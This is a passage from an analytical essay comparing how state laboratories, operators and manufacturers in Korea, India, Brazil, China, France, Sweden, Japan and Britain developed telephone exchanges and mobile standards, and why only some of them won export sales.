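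CPqD called its exchange Trópico because it was designed to work at 40°C and 80 per cent humidity without special cooling. Field trials of the Trópico R, for rural areas and small towns, began in 1984, and manufacture followed in 1986. Hobday doubted that Brazil should attempt a large version, because the country spent only $20 million to $30 million a year on all its telecommunications research and had little chance of winning export orders. CPqD went ahead and in 1987 completed a prototype of the Trópico RA, which could serve 100,000 lines.

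The reserved home market was weaker than it appeared. Telebrás had ordered about a million lines a year in the early 1970s, but a debt crisis cut its orders to fewer than 400,000 by 1982. Customers paid a surcharge on calls to finance the network's expansion, but the government planned to return only a tenth of it to the network in 1984.

Trópico's sales later recovered along with demand. *Experiencias brasileñas en investigación y desarrollo de telecomunicaciones* (ITU, 1998), a paper Brazil submitted to a United Nations conference, reports 2.2 million lines of the large exchange in service and more than 1.2 million terminals of the small one, together almost half of the country's digital network. The average price had fallen to $200 a line. Hobday had underestimated CPqD's ability to build a large exchange but was right about exports, since Mani found no major foreign sales.

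The government sold Telebrás in July 1998, and the new owners chose suppliers for their own reasons. CPqD became a private foundation. The state tried to preserve some of CPqD's market with a 1999 regulation favouring Brazilian technology, and later added a research fund and tax relief. *Coping with globalisation* (Mani 2004) treats this as part of a wider change in which trade rules and deregulation weakened the research grants and assured markets that public laboratories in Brazil, India and Korea had all relied on. CPqD survived by shifting more of its effort to software for telephone companies and equipment for internet-based networks. Mobile telephones and the internet were changing what operators bought at the same time, so the sale of Telebrás is not a clear test of whether buyers who were free to choose wanted Trópico.

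### China: from a foreign factory to competing firms

China's approach was almost the reverse of India's. It first let foreign companies make exchanges in China, on condition that they shared their technology. The most important joint venture, Shanghai Bell, was founded in 1984 with ITT's Belgian subsidiary and made the System 1240. *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up* (Liu and Dalum, 2008) summarises a 2005 study by the economists Qing Mu and Keun Lee, who found that knowledge spread from this factory to a Chinese research consortium and to Huawei, then a small private company.

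The consortium included an army engineering institute in Zhengzhou, where Wu Jiangxing's team completed China's first large digital exchange, the HJD-04, in 1991. In 1995 the state formed Great Dragon to sell it. According to the website Personal Learnings, the government originally chose Great Dragon, not Huawei, as its national champion, but did not give it a monopoly. Great Dragon had to compete with Datang, which grew out of the telecommunications ministry's research academy, with ZTE, which began in a state aerospace factory, and with Huawei.

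Huawei completed its first large exchange in about 1994. Liu and Dalum argue that Huawei and ZTE started in cheaper parts of the market, where foreign exchanges cost too much or did not suit Chinese conditions. They consider government support important but probably not the main cause of the two companies' success. *Catching-up through staged development and innovation* (Fan, 2010) describes a period in which many uncompetitive Chinese manufacturers failed, while stronger ones found new finance and learned management from foreign firms. Great Dragon, which had the country's first exchange design and the state's backing, was among those that failed.

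Huawei was a private company but grew with state support. By the mid-2000s, when its annual sales had reached $5.58 billion, it had a $10 billion credit line from the state-owned China Development Bank for expansion abroad, according to Voice&Data's *Chinese Companies*. Its foreign customers were free to buy elsewhere, but some may have chosen Huawei partly for its financing. China's record is therefore good evidence that public support for competing firms works, but weaker evidence that a public laboratory does.

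### Why firms became the exporters

Besides designing the exchange, a supplier to a foreign telephone company has to adapt the software to the buyer's network, install the equipment, lend the buyer money and supply parts for twenty years. A laboratory funded by grants and licence fees has neither the staff nor much reason to do this. A manufacturer earns its income from such work and can use one customer's complaints to improve the product for the next.

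But a manufacturer can do this only if its own engineers understand the design. The Korean companies had helped develop the TDX and later designed improved versions themselves. Indian manufacturers had no research departments, according to Mani's comparison of China and India, *The dragon vs. the elephant*. C-DOT's engineers therefore had to adapt its exchange for Egypt and Bhutan in 2001. In China, two of the three surviving champions were former public laboratories, so some of the people who had designed exchanges for the state later sold them.

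### What made the difference

*Explaining Divergent Stories of Catch-up in the Telecommunication Equipment Industry* (Lee, Mani and Mu, 2012) compares all four countries. They are the closest thing to a natural experiment on this subject, although each chose its own form of organisation and they differed in many other ways.

| | Korea | India | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer of the first exchange | ETRI, with four manufacturers | C-DOT | CPqD, with local firms | A research consortium that included an army institute |
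| First design for 10,000 lines or more | 1987 | 1991 | 1987 (prototype) | 1991 |
| Exports | 3.7 million lines in seven years | Small exchanges, to about 22 countries | No major sales | Huawei and ZTE became multinationals |

Mani attributes the different results to the strength of the links between laboratory, manufacturers and telephone operator. The Korean and Indian cases support this explanation well. The two countries began with similar budgets, and each had an exchange in regular service by the end of July 1986, although Korea's could serve 9,600 lines and India's only 128. In Korea, the operator wrote the requirements and the manufacturers helped with the design. In India, the manufacturers received a finished design, and the laboratory had been set up to avoid the operator.

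Brazil is the difficult case because its operator owned the laboratory, its manufacturers joined the development, and half the market was reserved for the result, yet no exporter emerged. These links did help produce an exchange that served much of the country. Close contact with users may be enough to develop something useful, as Mazzoleni and Nelson would predict, but not to make it competitive abroad.

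Market size, measured by population, does not explain the pattern either. Korea had by far the smallest population of the four countries and exported millions of lines. The size and regularity of orders may matter more. Korean factories produced almost 1.5 million TDX lines a year between 1990 and 1993, more than C-DOT's total in its first eight years. Orders on that scale pay for improvements and reveal faults quickly. But most of them came from Korea Telecom, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of the company's close relationship with ETRI.

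An early start gave no lasting advantage. Brazil had a prototype of a large exchange in the same year that Korea completed its first 10,000-line model, and China, which began last, eventually had the most successful exporters. China may have gained from waiting, because chips were cheaper by then and Shanghai Bell had already shown Chinese engineers how a modern exchange worked.

The best rival explanation is that Korea's links worked because they were with capable manufacturers. Samsung and LG were large companies with engineers, money and experience of selling electronics abroad, while CPqD often worked with new and small Brazilian firms. Huawei shows that a capable manufacturer did not have to be a conglomerate, or even large at the start. Domestic ownership may have mattered too. Lee (2005), in *Making a Technological Catch-up*, argues that foreign subsidiaries are a good place to learn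 at first, but that a country cannot rely on them to develop its technology. Brazil's largest manufacturers were Ericsson and other foreign groups, which had no reason to promote Trópico abroad even after Brazilian investors took majority stakes.

Evans's idea of embedded autonomy fits India best. C-DOT recruited able engineers and let them work without interference, but it had weak ties to its main customer, and its licensees could make its exchanges but not improve them. Its autonomy also ended when its patron lost an election. Brazil fits less well, because CPqD had the strong ties that C-DOT lacked and still did not export.

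Four cases are too few to establish which of these causes mattered most. They do show that a public laboratory could design a working digital exchange on a modest budget, as ETRI, C-DOT and CPqD all did. Large-scale foreign sales came only where domestic manufacturers could develop the design further themselves. In India only C-DOT could do this, so the country's next generation of equipment depended on whether C-DOT could keep its engineers.

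## Keeping engineers and following a moving technology: the shift to mobile telephones

C-DOT and ETRI both had working digital exchanges in the early 1990s, just before customers began to want mobile telephones. A mobile network needs exchanges, but it also needs radio base stations, handsets and software that tracks callers as they move between stations. Engineers who had spent ten years on wired exchanges had to learn all this or be replaced by people who knew it, while private firms were hiring the same people.

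### What India's auditor found at C-DOT

In a 2007 report, the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's state auditor, reviewed 23 of C-DOT's 46 projects from 2000 to 2006. C-DOT had developed the technology in 11 of them and part of it in four. It had fully transferred and commercialised only three. Sixteen projects ran between 6 and 70 months late.

The 23 projects yielded three commercial products, which may be an acceptable result for research, where many attempts should fail. But a laboratory that takes risks needs to find out quickly which ideas have failed, and most of these projects were delayed. The longest delay was nearly as long as the founders' entire time running C-DOT.

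Over the same period the number of engineers in post fell 37 per cent, from 903 to 571. Between 7 and 22 per cent of the staff left each year. A four-year project that loses 7 per cent of its team each year has three quarters of the original engineers at the end, while one that loses 22 per cent has little more than a third. People who leave also take with them the reasons for earlier design choices, which their replacements have to work out again.

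Products that arrived late met cheaper alternatives. C-DOT's royalties from manufacturers fell from 28.65 crore rupees (about $6 million) to 1.12 crore.

Departures cannot explain all of that fall. The royalties of 2000 came from exchanges that C-DOT had designed years before, and sales of those exchanges would have shrunk even if nobody had left. Some engineers may have left because the product was in decline. The audit's figures are consistent with departures and decline each contributing to the other, but they do not show which effect was larger.

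C-DOT blamed its market, in which mobile telephones were replacing fixed lines and telephone companies bought from the lowest bidder through tenders that required proven equipment. The complaint about tenders is reasonable, because a new design cannot have a service record until somebody buys it. A large foreign manufacturer can also cut its price on one contract and recover the money on others. However, tenders do not explain why a design was ready for sale years late.

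The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 10 of 2007*, an audit of the state telephone company BSNL, notes that the government's telephone service received its mobile licence in February 2000, so C-DOT knew from the start of the period that its main customer was going to build a mobile network. BSNL built it with GSM, the European standard for digital mobile telephones, for which foreign manufacturers already sold equipment worldwide.

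A product can also become obsolete after engineers finish it. Lok Sabha's *Centre for C-DOT* (2000), a minister's written answer to the lower house of India's parliament, describes a plan to bring telegraph services to villages in the north-east by satellite. The idea came from the Planning Commission. Two public laboratories designed the terminals between 1986 and 1989, and C-DOT took over the project when it absorbed one of the laboratories. The pilot had 50 terminals, with another 1,000 to follow.

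The terminals had passed their tests by 1989. The user then asked for an extra feature that would have required a completely new design, and the project stopped. According to the members of parliament who raised the matter, a more modern radio system replaced it in 1994. The state auditor concluded that 3.81 crore rupees had been wasted on technology that was obsolete before anyone adopted it. The minister answered that not every research project can end in a product.

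The minister had a point, and stopping at the pilot was much cheaper than making the other 1,000 terminals. But the user's wish for another feature should have been known before the design was complete. In Korea, the telephone company itself had written the requirements for the TDX exchange.

### C-DOT's return with 4G

After the audit, C-DOT moved further into software. Its *Annual Report 2008-09* describes it as a serious competitor in network-management software for telephone companies, and lists systems that monitor communications for the security services among its important projects. The state was the natural customer for the monitoring systems, so work on them could keep engineers employed but could not show whether C-DOT was competitive.

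C-DOT's largest later project was the core of BSNL's 4G network. The core is the software that identifies each phone, routes its data and maintains the connection as the user moves, so it does much of the work an exchange once did. Tejas Networks, a company in the Tata group, made the radio equipment, and Tata Consultancy Services put the system together. This time C-DOT's partners were large Indian firms with their own engineers.

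IANS's *C-DOT must take 'Made in India' telecom technologies to world* (2026) reports that the system now runs on about 100,000 towers. C-DOT has about 1,565 employees, more than half of them under 40. That number covers all staff, so it can't be compared directly with the 571 engineers in the audit, but the centre has recovered from its low point.

However, BSNL's 4G network came very late. It opened nationally nine years after Jio, a private Indian operator, opened its own in September 2016. Jio used equipment from Samsung, one of the manufacturers that had learned to make telephone exchanges by working with ETRI.

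At C-DOT's foundation day in August 2026, the communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, acknowledged that India had lagged behind in 4G. He urged the centre to turn research into commercial products faster and to sell them abroad. BSNL's 100,000 towers show that the equipment works on a large scale, but BSNL is state-owned and had little choice of supplier, so it is still unclear whether foreign operators would choose the equipment.

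### Korea and CDMA

Callers on a mobile network must share a limited band of radio frequencies. Time division multiple access (TDMA), which GSM uses, gives each call a brief turn on a frequency, much as a digital exchange does on a wire. Code division multiple access (CDMA) lets many calls use the same frequencies at once and marks each with its own code so that the receiver can pick it out.

ETRI first planned to develop TDMA, and its *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era* explains why it switched to CDMA. Companies in Europe and North America had almost finished their TDMA systems, so Korea would have been late again and dependent on foreign technology. Qualcomm, an American company, had a CDMA test system that promised three times the capacity of TDMA, but no operator had yet used CDMA commercially. Korean manufacturers preferred GSM, and ETRI's researchers spent more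 time persuading people than doing research. In May 1991, the institute signed a joint development agreement with Qualcomm.

The old exchange, the TDX, proved useful in this shift. ETRI's *CDMA* (2015) recounts a dispute in July 1993 over how the new system should switch calls. Qualcomm wanted packet switching, which splits each conversation into small blocks and sends them separately. ETRI insisted on circuit switching, which holds a path open for the whole call, because ETRI could adapt the TDX for this and much of Korea's network already used the TDX.

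ETRI worked out the detailed design itself rather than wait for Qualcomm's blueprints, and connected its largest exchange, the TDX-10, to a mobile test system. An improved version carried its first call on 17 April 1994. Qualcomm's preference for packet switching was the more modern one, since telephone networks eventually moved to it. But ETRI's engineers had very little time, and its choice let them build on what they knew.

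Time was short because two ministries had quarrelled. The commerce ministry wanted Korea's second mobile operator to use TDMA, and the communications ministry responded by bringing the deadline for CDMA forward by two years, to 1995. ETRI introduced weekly progress reports and a formal method of scheduling interdependent tasks.

Samsung, LG, Hyundai and Maxon, which had joined the project as manufacturers in January 1993, developed their own commercial versions. A project group then tested these on about a thousand points. Calls succeeded 98 per cent of the time, and the requirement was 95 per cent.

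Mani gives the research cost as 78 billion won (about $100 million), but Samsung alone spent more than $200 million. Mobile operators also had to contribute a share of their revenue to research, and new subscribers paid a special tax of about $50. ETRI's budget was therefore probably well under half of the total. Mani also calculates that sales of CDMA equipment were almost 700 times the research cost. That ratio greatly overstates the return on ETRI's research, because it leaves out the companies' spending and counts all their revenue as a benefit.

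Commercial CDMA service began in Incheon in January 1996 and reached Seoul in April. ETRI calls it the first in the world, but Qualcomm's history, which Mani quotes, dates the technology's introduction to 1995, and Hutchison opened a CDMA network in Hong Kong that year. Korea was the first country to adopt CDMA as a national standard.

South Korea's main mobile operator also had a foreign supplier. RCR Wireless' *CDMA Receives a Cool Reception in South Korea* reports that AT&T had a five-year contract, which AT&T valued at $540 million, to supply the operator with CDMA and analogue equipment.

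ETRI notes that Korean companies made all of the million or so mobile phones sold in the country by the end of 1996, but the government had given those companies a head start by banning other digital standards. Samsung and LG, which RCR Wireless described as fierce competitors, both wanted to sell abroad. Samsung agreed to supply 300,000 phones in 1997 and a million in 1998 to Sprint, an American operator that could have bought them elsewhere.

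Korea's CDMA exports grew from $662 million in 1998 to $3.49 billion in 2002, according to ministry figures reproduced by Mani. Phones made up 96 per cent of the 2002 total, while network systems, where ETRI's exchange had mattered most, brought in only $151 million. ETRI had helped its partners enter the market early, and they earned most of their money there from phones, a consumer product they already knew how to make and sell.

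Korean manufacturers paid Qualcomm royalties to use its patents, at 5.25 per cent of the factory price of each phone sold at home and 5.75 per cent for each one sold abroad. Fierce Wireless' *South Korea's CDMA phone royalties reach $2.63B* cites a government estimate that they paid $2.63 billion over ten years. Because the royalty depended on the price of the whole phone, Qualcomm earned more when a manufacturer added a camera. Qualcomm also supplied modem chips, and in 2009 Korea's competition authority put its share of the domestic market for them at 99.4 per cent.

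ETRI recovered a little of this money. An arbitration court ruled in December 2000 that Qualcomm had to share its Korean royalties with the institute (Gregson 2000, *Court rules Qualcomm must share Korean royalties*). The award included a single payment of about $80 million and part of later royalties. The manufacturers' licences were separate contracts, as Qualcomm (2006) pointed out. Royalties of about 5% of a phone's price were a heavy charge, but Samsung and LG still became two of the world's five largest phone makers by 2003.

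The two companies could not have reached that size by selling only CDMA phones. GSM had about five times as many subscribers as CDMA in early 2004, and Korean manufacturers had learned to make GSM phones too.

### WiBro

Korea next tried to establish a wireless standard of its own. WiBro, short for wireless broadband, gave people faster internet access on the move than the mobile networks of the early 2000s. ETRI began the project in January 2003 with Samsung as co-developer and four operators as partners. The links between laboratory, manufacturer and customer were as close as they had been for CDMA.

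WiBro worked technically, but the operators had conflicting interests. KT, the former Korea Telecom, had a saturated fixed-line business and saw WiBro as a way into mobile services, including voice calls. SK Telecom, which already ran the largest mobile network, feared that WiBro would take its customers and opposed offering voice calls on it. A third company returned its licence before the service opened. In June 2006, the only WiBro device on sale was a laptop card. Phone makers did not want to design handsets for a network with so few users, and without handsets, the network attracted few new customers.

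KT and SK Telecom signed up about 500,000 subscribers in five years, according to Asia Business Daily, and the government gave up on the standard in 2013. The last service closed in 2018. Foreign sales also fell far short of the developers' expectations.

Kim, Park and Paik surveyed WiBro specialists, who blamed low investment in the network and marketing, weak government promotion and a lack of services. Two of the three researchers worked at ETRI, which had developed the technology, and the specialists' answers do not explain why the operators invested so little. SK Telecom, at least, had a sound commercial reason, since it could offer faster data by upgrading the network it already owned. When CDMA arrived, by contrast, the old analogue network was overloaded and the government allowed no other digital system.

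### TD-SCDMA and China's place in 4G

China first tried to enter the mobile business through handsets. *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars* (Marukawa, 2014) describes how a state-affiliated institute spent six years developing a GSM phone and passed the design to domestic electronics companies in 1998. The government subsidised these companies and barred new foreign manufacturers from the market. Domestic brands went from nothing to 55 per cent of sales by 2003, but soon lost market share to Nokia and other companies that produced on a far larger scale. Officials concluded that China needed to control the underlying technology.

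They chose TD-SCDMA, a standard for third-generation (3G) networks. It alternates between the two directions of a call on one frequency band, while the rival standards use a separate band for each direction. A government institute had developed it from work by Siemens and several Chinese-American engineers, and the state-owned company Datang held the core patents. The communications ministry provided 700 million renminbi to the manufacturers that joined, which then paid it to Datang in licence fees. The ministry also gave TD-SCDMA almost as much radio spectrum as the two foreign standards combined.

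The ministry also barred Chinese operators from opening 3G networks until TD-SCDMA was ready. The country therefore had no 3G service until 2009, eight years after the first networks elsewhere. Finally, the ministry made China Mobile, the country's largest operator, use the standard against its wishes.

According to Marukawa, China Mobile had 71 per cent of the country's 2G subscribers at the end of 2012 but only 38 per cent of its 3G subscribers. Handsets for TD-SCDMA were scarce, while dozens of manufacturers already made phones for the other two 3G standards. Marukawa puts TD-SCDMA users worldwide at 51 million at the end of 2011. China Mobile alone had 51.2 million, so practically nobody outside China was using the standard.

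Datang gained little even at home. TechNode's *The TD-SCDMA drama who win and who loss* (2011) recounts a conversation with an engineer who had worked on the technology at Datang and two other companies and thought China had got nothing out of it. One engineer's opinion is weak evidence, but it agrees with the subscriber figures. Yan and Li's *Balancing Between 'De Facto' and 'De Jure' in Standard-setting Strategy* nevertheless counts TD-SCDMA as a success, but its subject is how a latecomer gets a standard accepted. The International Telecommunication Union did recognise TD-SCDMA, which allowed operators to use it but gave them no reason to.

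Supporters argued that the investment would pay off in the next generation. China Economic Review's *4G laying the groundwork* reported official backing for TD-LTE, a 4G standard that also uses one band for both directions, and suggested that the work would get Chinese operators into early 4G trials. TD-LTE did better abroad than its predecessor. By October 2013, 23 operators in 18 countries had adopted it, compared with 260 in 95 countries for the main version of LTE.

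But TD-LTE is less of a Chinese standard than its history suggests. GSMA Intelligence describes the two versions of LTE as essentially one standard, and a single chip can handle both. A foreign operator that chose TD-LTE was not cut off from the rest of the industry, as it would have been with TD-SCDMA. China Mobile's customers could use phones that worked on five kinds of network.

Marukawa goes further and doubts that owning a standard still had much value by then. Once a phone can use several standards, customers can change networks easily and patent holders cannot charge much. Apple became a leading phone maker without helping to create any of the standards. That argument may underestimate what Chinese engineers learned from designing a complete mobile system, a benefit that would not appear in licence income. But Huawei and ZTE also sold equipment for the foreign standards, so their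 later success abroad is poor evidence that TD-SCDMA was necessary.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Secure public funding appears to help a laboratory replace the people it loses. ETRI's private competitors offered better pay and careers, and many people in Korea thought that it no longer attracted the best engineers. Yet by Mani's figures, its research staff grew from 1,290 in 1997 to 1,633 in 2003, when the government supplied about 80 per cent of its income. These totals do not show how many experienced people left. ETRI's researchers also complained that most of the money came as short grants for specific projects, which made long-term research hard to plan. Neither ETRI's experience nor C-DOT's clearly shows whether higher salaries alone would have kept people.

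The evidence is better for having companies' engineers take part in development, so that a country loses less when people leave the laboratory. ETRI's *Ushering in the Third Generation* recalls that partner companies took back all the engineers they had lent to the institute's 3G project so they could prepare for the operators' tests. Those engineers went straight to work on products. India also benefited from C-DOT's training, and Mani credits the centre with preparing the way for the country's software and contract research industries. But in the early 2000s no Indian equipment maker was strong enough to use that experience to compete with Samsung or Huawei.

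None of these cases shows a reliable way to avoid obsolescence by choosing the right technology. ETRI backed CDMA before anyone had proved it and succeeded, then backed WiBro with many of the same partners and failed. GSM, which ETRI had rejected, won most of the world market. CDMA did not have to be the right choice everywhere, because Samsung and LG could make phones for whichever network a customer used, whereas Datang depended much more on a single standard.

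## The guaranteed buyer: state telephone monopolies in France, Sweden, Japan and Britain

From the 1960s, the state telephone operators of France, Sweden, Japan and Britain each helped to develop a computer-controlled exchange that they intended to use. They did not have to be ordered to adopt it, whereas China's government had to order its largest mobile operator to use TD-SCDMA. The four operators had practically no competitors at home, so the engineers knew who would buy the exchanges. The French E10 and the Swedish AXE also sold well abroad, but Britain's System X did not.

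### How a guaranteed buyer speeds development

A telephone operator can write the specification for a new exchange because it knows things a laboratory can only guess, such as how many people call in the busiest hour, which faults cost most to repair and which old exchanges the new one must work with. It then pays for the research before there is anything to sell. A monopoly can spread this cost, and the cost of designs that fail, over every telephone bill in the country, whereas a manufacturer must fund it from its own sales or borrow from a bank.

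Once a prototype exists, the operator connects it to real callers and lets the engineers fix faults. A successful trial also gives the equipment the service record that other buyers ask for, which C-DOT's new designs lacked. Finally, the operator promises large orders, so manufacturers can equip a factory and spread the development cost over many lines. Korea Telecom did all this for the TDX, and NASA later did much of it for private rocket companies.

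The same closeness can make a product hard to sell elsewhere. Every national network had its own signals between exchanges, method of charging for calls and maintenance routines, and engineers who work for one operator build these in. The British supplier STC, for example, advertised in the Post Office Electrical Engineers' Journal (1971) that all its systems were "designed to integrate with the British network". A foreign buyer then has to pay for features it does not need and wait for the ones it does. A manufacturer with a full order book at home also has little reason to send its best people abroad.

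### France: the E10 and Minitel

CNET, the French state's telecommunications laboratory, designed the E10's forerunner, PLATON. According to LaFibre.info, the decision to test it came in 1965. The planners wanted a network around Lannion, in Brittany, that could pass calls between exchanges in digital form without converting them back. A company called SLE prepared CNET's design for manufacture.

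The first E10 exchange opened at Perros-Guirec in 1970, and four more followed nearby that year. *Historique du système E 10*, a brochure from the telecommunications office of the Paris region, lists 11 exchanges with about 50,000 lines by 1975. The one at Poitiers served 9,000 subscribers. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, opened its first digital exchange in 1976, six years after Perros-Guirec.

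The E10 was not ready for mass production when France most needed telephones. A former official recalls in a memoir published by Colidre that it could not meet the administration's urgent bulk orders in time. The administration adopted other exchanges, including Sweden's AXE, but kept paying the manufacturer CIT to develop the E10. A CNET engineer from Lannion also joined CIT's team. A firm that depended on sales might well have dropped the design at that point.

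The patience led to large sales. Waterfield (1983), in *CIT‐Alcatel, 'Division Microélectronique (Hybride)', France*, reports orders from 30 countries and a total of 10.5 million lines up to 1982, which apparently includes orders in France. As with Korea's exports, cheap credit may have won some of the orders. In a speech reproduced by Histelfrance (2025), the telecommunications minister Louis Mexandeau called electronic switching a perfect example of what national political will could achieve in an industry dominated by multinationals.

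Minitel fits that argument less well. It was a small terminal with a screen and keyboard that connected to text services over the telephone line, beginning with the telephone directory. Nobody would want a terminal without services, which nobody would create until there were users. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* describes how the state operator solved this by ordering millions of terminals from French manufacturers and giving them away.

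The number of Minitel terminals peaked at 6.5 million, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, and people used the system for 90 million hours in 1993. They paid by the minute for most services, so those hours are good evidence that they found Minitel useful, even though they had not chosen their terminals in a shop.

But Minitel sold poorly abroad, and an OECD study discusses its limited export markets alongside France's lag in home computers and internet use. In France, one administration controlled the data network, subsidised the terminals and could approve or refuse private services, as Hart explains in *The Teletel/Minitel System in France*. A foreign operator would have had to copy all of this, because the terminal was worth little on its own. Use had fallen to 65 million hours by 2000, and the service closed in 2012.

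### Sweden: Ellemtel and the AXE

Ericsson, Sweden's manufacturer, was already a multinational. It had been working on a computer-controlled exchange, the AKE, since the early 1960s, while Televerket, the state telephone operator, developed its own. Both projects ran late and over budget. The AKE was too slow and expensive for large exchanges, and Australia's telephone administration, an important customer, chose an American system instead.

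In 1970 Televerket and Ericsson formed a development company, Ellemtel, which they owned equally. Many Ericsson managers disliked giving such an important project to a firm half owned by the state. Ellemtel had no factory, and its owners were to manufacture what it designed. Ericsson's *Ellemtel and the axe* reports that more than half of Ellemtel's first staff came from Televerket.

Of the two owners, Televerket needed an exchange for the Swedish network, while Ericsson needed one it could sell in as many countries as possible. Each wrote its own specification, and the engineers spent about a year reconciling the two. To meet both, they built the AXE from separate modules with standard connections, so that one part could change without disturbing the others.

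In 1972 Ellemtel proposed to develop a special processor for the AXE, at an extra cost of 100 million kronor. Ericsson could not pay for this and also continue developing its own exchange, the AKE. Televerket backed the new design, and after what Fridlund, in *From AKE to AXE*, calls "considerable internal turmoil", Ericsson ended development of the AKE and put almost its whole research budget into Ellemtel. Over the next four years the project replaced no managers, and only one person resigned. In 1974 Ellemtel stopped accepting changes so that the prototype would be ready for Ericsson's centenary.

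The first AXE began regular operation at Södertälje, near Stockholm, in early 1977. Ericsson's *Development of the AXE system* puts the development cost at about 500 million kronor (roughly $110 million), of which Ericsson paid three quarters. By the end of the 1970s, Finland, France, Australia and Saudi Arabia had received deliveries, and several of these orders led to important improvements to the system. The AXE doubled Ericsson's share of the world market.

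It also got the company into mobile telephony. Sweden, Norway and Denmark ordered a mobile version in 1978. Finland had chosen the Japanese firm NEC, according to Ericsson's *The decision on the NMT exchange*, but followed its neighbours to preserve Nordic cooperation. After this start with the Nordic state operators, Ericsson had orders for almost 400 mobile exchanges by 1992, 40 per cent of the world market.

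### Japan: NTT and its family of suppliers

The laboratories of NTT, Japan's public telephone corporation, developed exchanges with four manufacturers: NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and Oki. According to Fujitsu, when NTT began to install coaxial cable in 1954, it let suppliers use foreign technology but required them to make every part in Japan and keep to NTT's dimensions.

In 1964 NTT announced a ten-year plan for computer-controlled exchanges. According to OKI, the plan called for a laboratory prototype by the end of the 1966 financial year, then a second prototype for field tests, and commercial use in 1973. It gave a common direction to work that the companies had been doing separately. The D10 exchange, which still switched calls in analogue form, entered commercial service in 1972.

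Japan was slower to adopt digital switching, although one of its researchers, Hiroshi Inose, had invented a basic part of the method in the 1950s. Kawashima (2015), in *Historical Development of Switching System Technology for PSTN*, explains that components were too expensive when NTT first studied digital switching in the 1960s. NTT introduced the digital D60, which connected other exchanges, in 1982 and the D70, which served subscribers directly, in 1983, more than a decade after Perros-Guirec. It then installed the D70 in nearly every exchange building in the country, and in April 1988 used it to open the world's first commercial ISDN service, which carried voice and data over the same digital line.

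The D70 met NTT's needs at home, but Japan's exports came from the manufacturers' own designs. NEC was selling its NEAX 61 digital exchange abroad before NTT had put any digital exchange into service. The suppliers had learned a great deal from NTT's projects, but they built separate exchanges for foreign customers to avoid NTT's peculiarities.

### Britain: System X

The System X telephone exchange began in 1968 with an advisory group made up of the Post Office, which then ran Britain's telephones, and its suppliers. The Post Office designed the exchange jointly with GEC, Plessey and STC, which competed for its orders. Dudhnath, a participant in an online discussion, recalls that Plessey designed the switch, GEC the processor and STC the concentrator, which gathers many subscribers' lines onto fewer circuits.

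The first System X exchange opened in London on 1 July 1980. This was ahead of the end-of-1981 date planned in the Post Office Electrical Engineers' Journal (1979), but twelve years after the advisory group first met. According to the Science Museum Group's *System X circuit board from digital switching subsystem, 1980*, this slow development caused the failure to sell System X around the world.

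Grace's Guide's *British Telecommunications Systems* puts the cost of developing System X at £200 million (about $420 million in 1979), almost four times as much as the AXE. Inflation explains part of the gap. By 1985 the total had reached £350 million, according to a speaker in the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *British Telecom Foreign Purchases* (1985). The partners formed a company in 1979 to sell System X abroad, but by 1982 it had no orders.

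In 1984 the British government privatised its telephone service, by then a separate company called British Telecom (BT). BT kept System X as its main exchange but also wanted a second supplier. It approached six companies, invited three to tender and chose the AXE, known in Britain as System Y. The new regulator, Oftel, recommended limiting foreign exchanges to 20 per cent of BT's purchases over three years, but BT refused.

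Lord Orr-Ewing asked in the House of Lords how any British salesman could sell equipment abroad when the national operator bought from overseas. The dates do not support blaming weak exports on those purchases, because System X had already failed to win orders abroad while its home market was secure. Ministers had also supported the export campaigns with aid money. In the year to March 1988, GEC exported £40.8 million of telecommunications and business systems from Britain, almost the same as four years earlier. Its total telecommunications sales that year were £492 million.

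In 1988 GEC and Plessey combined their telephone businesses as GPT. GEC and the German company Siemens, which wanted to buy Plessey, described GPT as "small and essentially domestic" in the Monopolies and Mergers Commission's *Views of the main parties*. They said its sales would fall once BT had finished modernising its network, and that it could not afford to develop the next generation alone. They had a reason to make GPT look weak, but GEC's export figures support their description.

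### Why the AXE sold abroad and System X did not

| | E10 | AXE | NTT's exchanges | System X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1965 | 1970 | 1964 | 1968 |
| First regular service | 1970 | 1977 | 1972 (analogue), 1982 (digital) | 1980 |
| Main developers | CNET and CIT | Ellemtel | NTT and four suppliers | Post Office and three suppliers |
| Early foreign sales | Orders from 30 countries by 1982 | Deliveries to four countries by 1980 | Suppliers exported their own designs | No orders by 1982 |

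Ericsson's existing customers abroad clearly helped, because its international sales network could get a good exchange considered quickly. When Australia ordered the AXE, the company's magazine, Ericsson Review (1977), ran the headline "Once Again Australia Chooses LM Ericsson". But the same salesmen had limited success when they offered the same customers the AKE, which was too slow and expensive.

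Another explanation is the AXE's modular design. Ericsson's *AXE a multi dimensional system* describes how the factory could test a module in Sweden and ship it anywhere, and how digital parts could later replace analogue ones. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering gives an independent example from Australia, where engineers placed small remote AXE units in many locations to bring digital service quickly to large users.

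System X also consisted of subsystems, however, so modularity alone does not distinguish the two products. The reasons for dividing up the exchange differed. Ellemtel had to satisfy a domestic and an international owner from the start, so it needed parts it could adapt. In Britain the division also shared the work among three companies, and the specification came from one operator with more than 6,000 local exchanges to replace.

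In Britain's committee, as in the other countries' projects, the number of participants mattered less than whether somebody could settle a dispute between them. Ellemtel had two equal owners with conflicting aims, but it also had one project manager and a stable team, and it could freeze the design. NTT worked with four rival suppliers and still put the D10 into service a year before its target. Korea's TDX had four manufacturers too. Ellemtel's owners were a buyer and a seller who both gained if the exchange was good, whereas GEC, Plessey and STC each had an interest in winning work from the other two.

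An exporter's influence on the specification is the best supported of these explanations. It accounts for both the modular design and the sales, and it fits Japan, where NEC exported a product that NTT had not specified. Molina's *The Development of Public Switching Systems in the UK and Sweden* gives more weight to the long histories behind the two systems, which included Ericsson's decades of foreign business. France fits less well, because the E10 sold in 30 countries even though CNET designed it for a French network. The E10 was years ahead of most competitors, which may have made up for this.

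### Whether Ericsson needed the state

The main evidence that it did is the AKE. Ericsson had tried to build a computer-controlled exchange largely by itself and had fallen behind. Televerket's director general, Bertil Bjurel, remembered Ericsson's chief executive as "more or less desperate" in 1969. Televerket then supplied a quarter of the money, more than half of the first engineers, the test site and the support that settled the dispute of 1972. Fridlund's *Switching Relations and Trajectories* (2000) treats the whole project as a case of public procurement.

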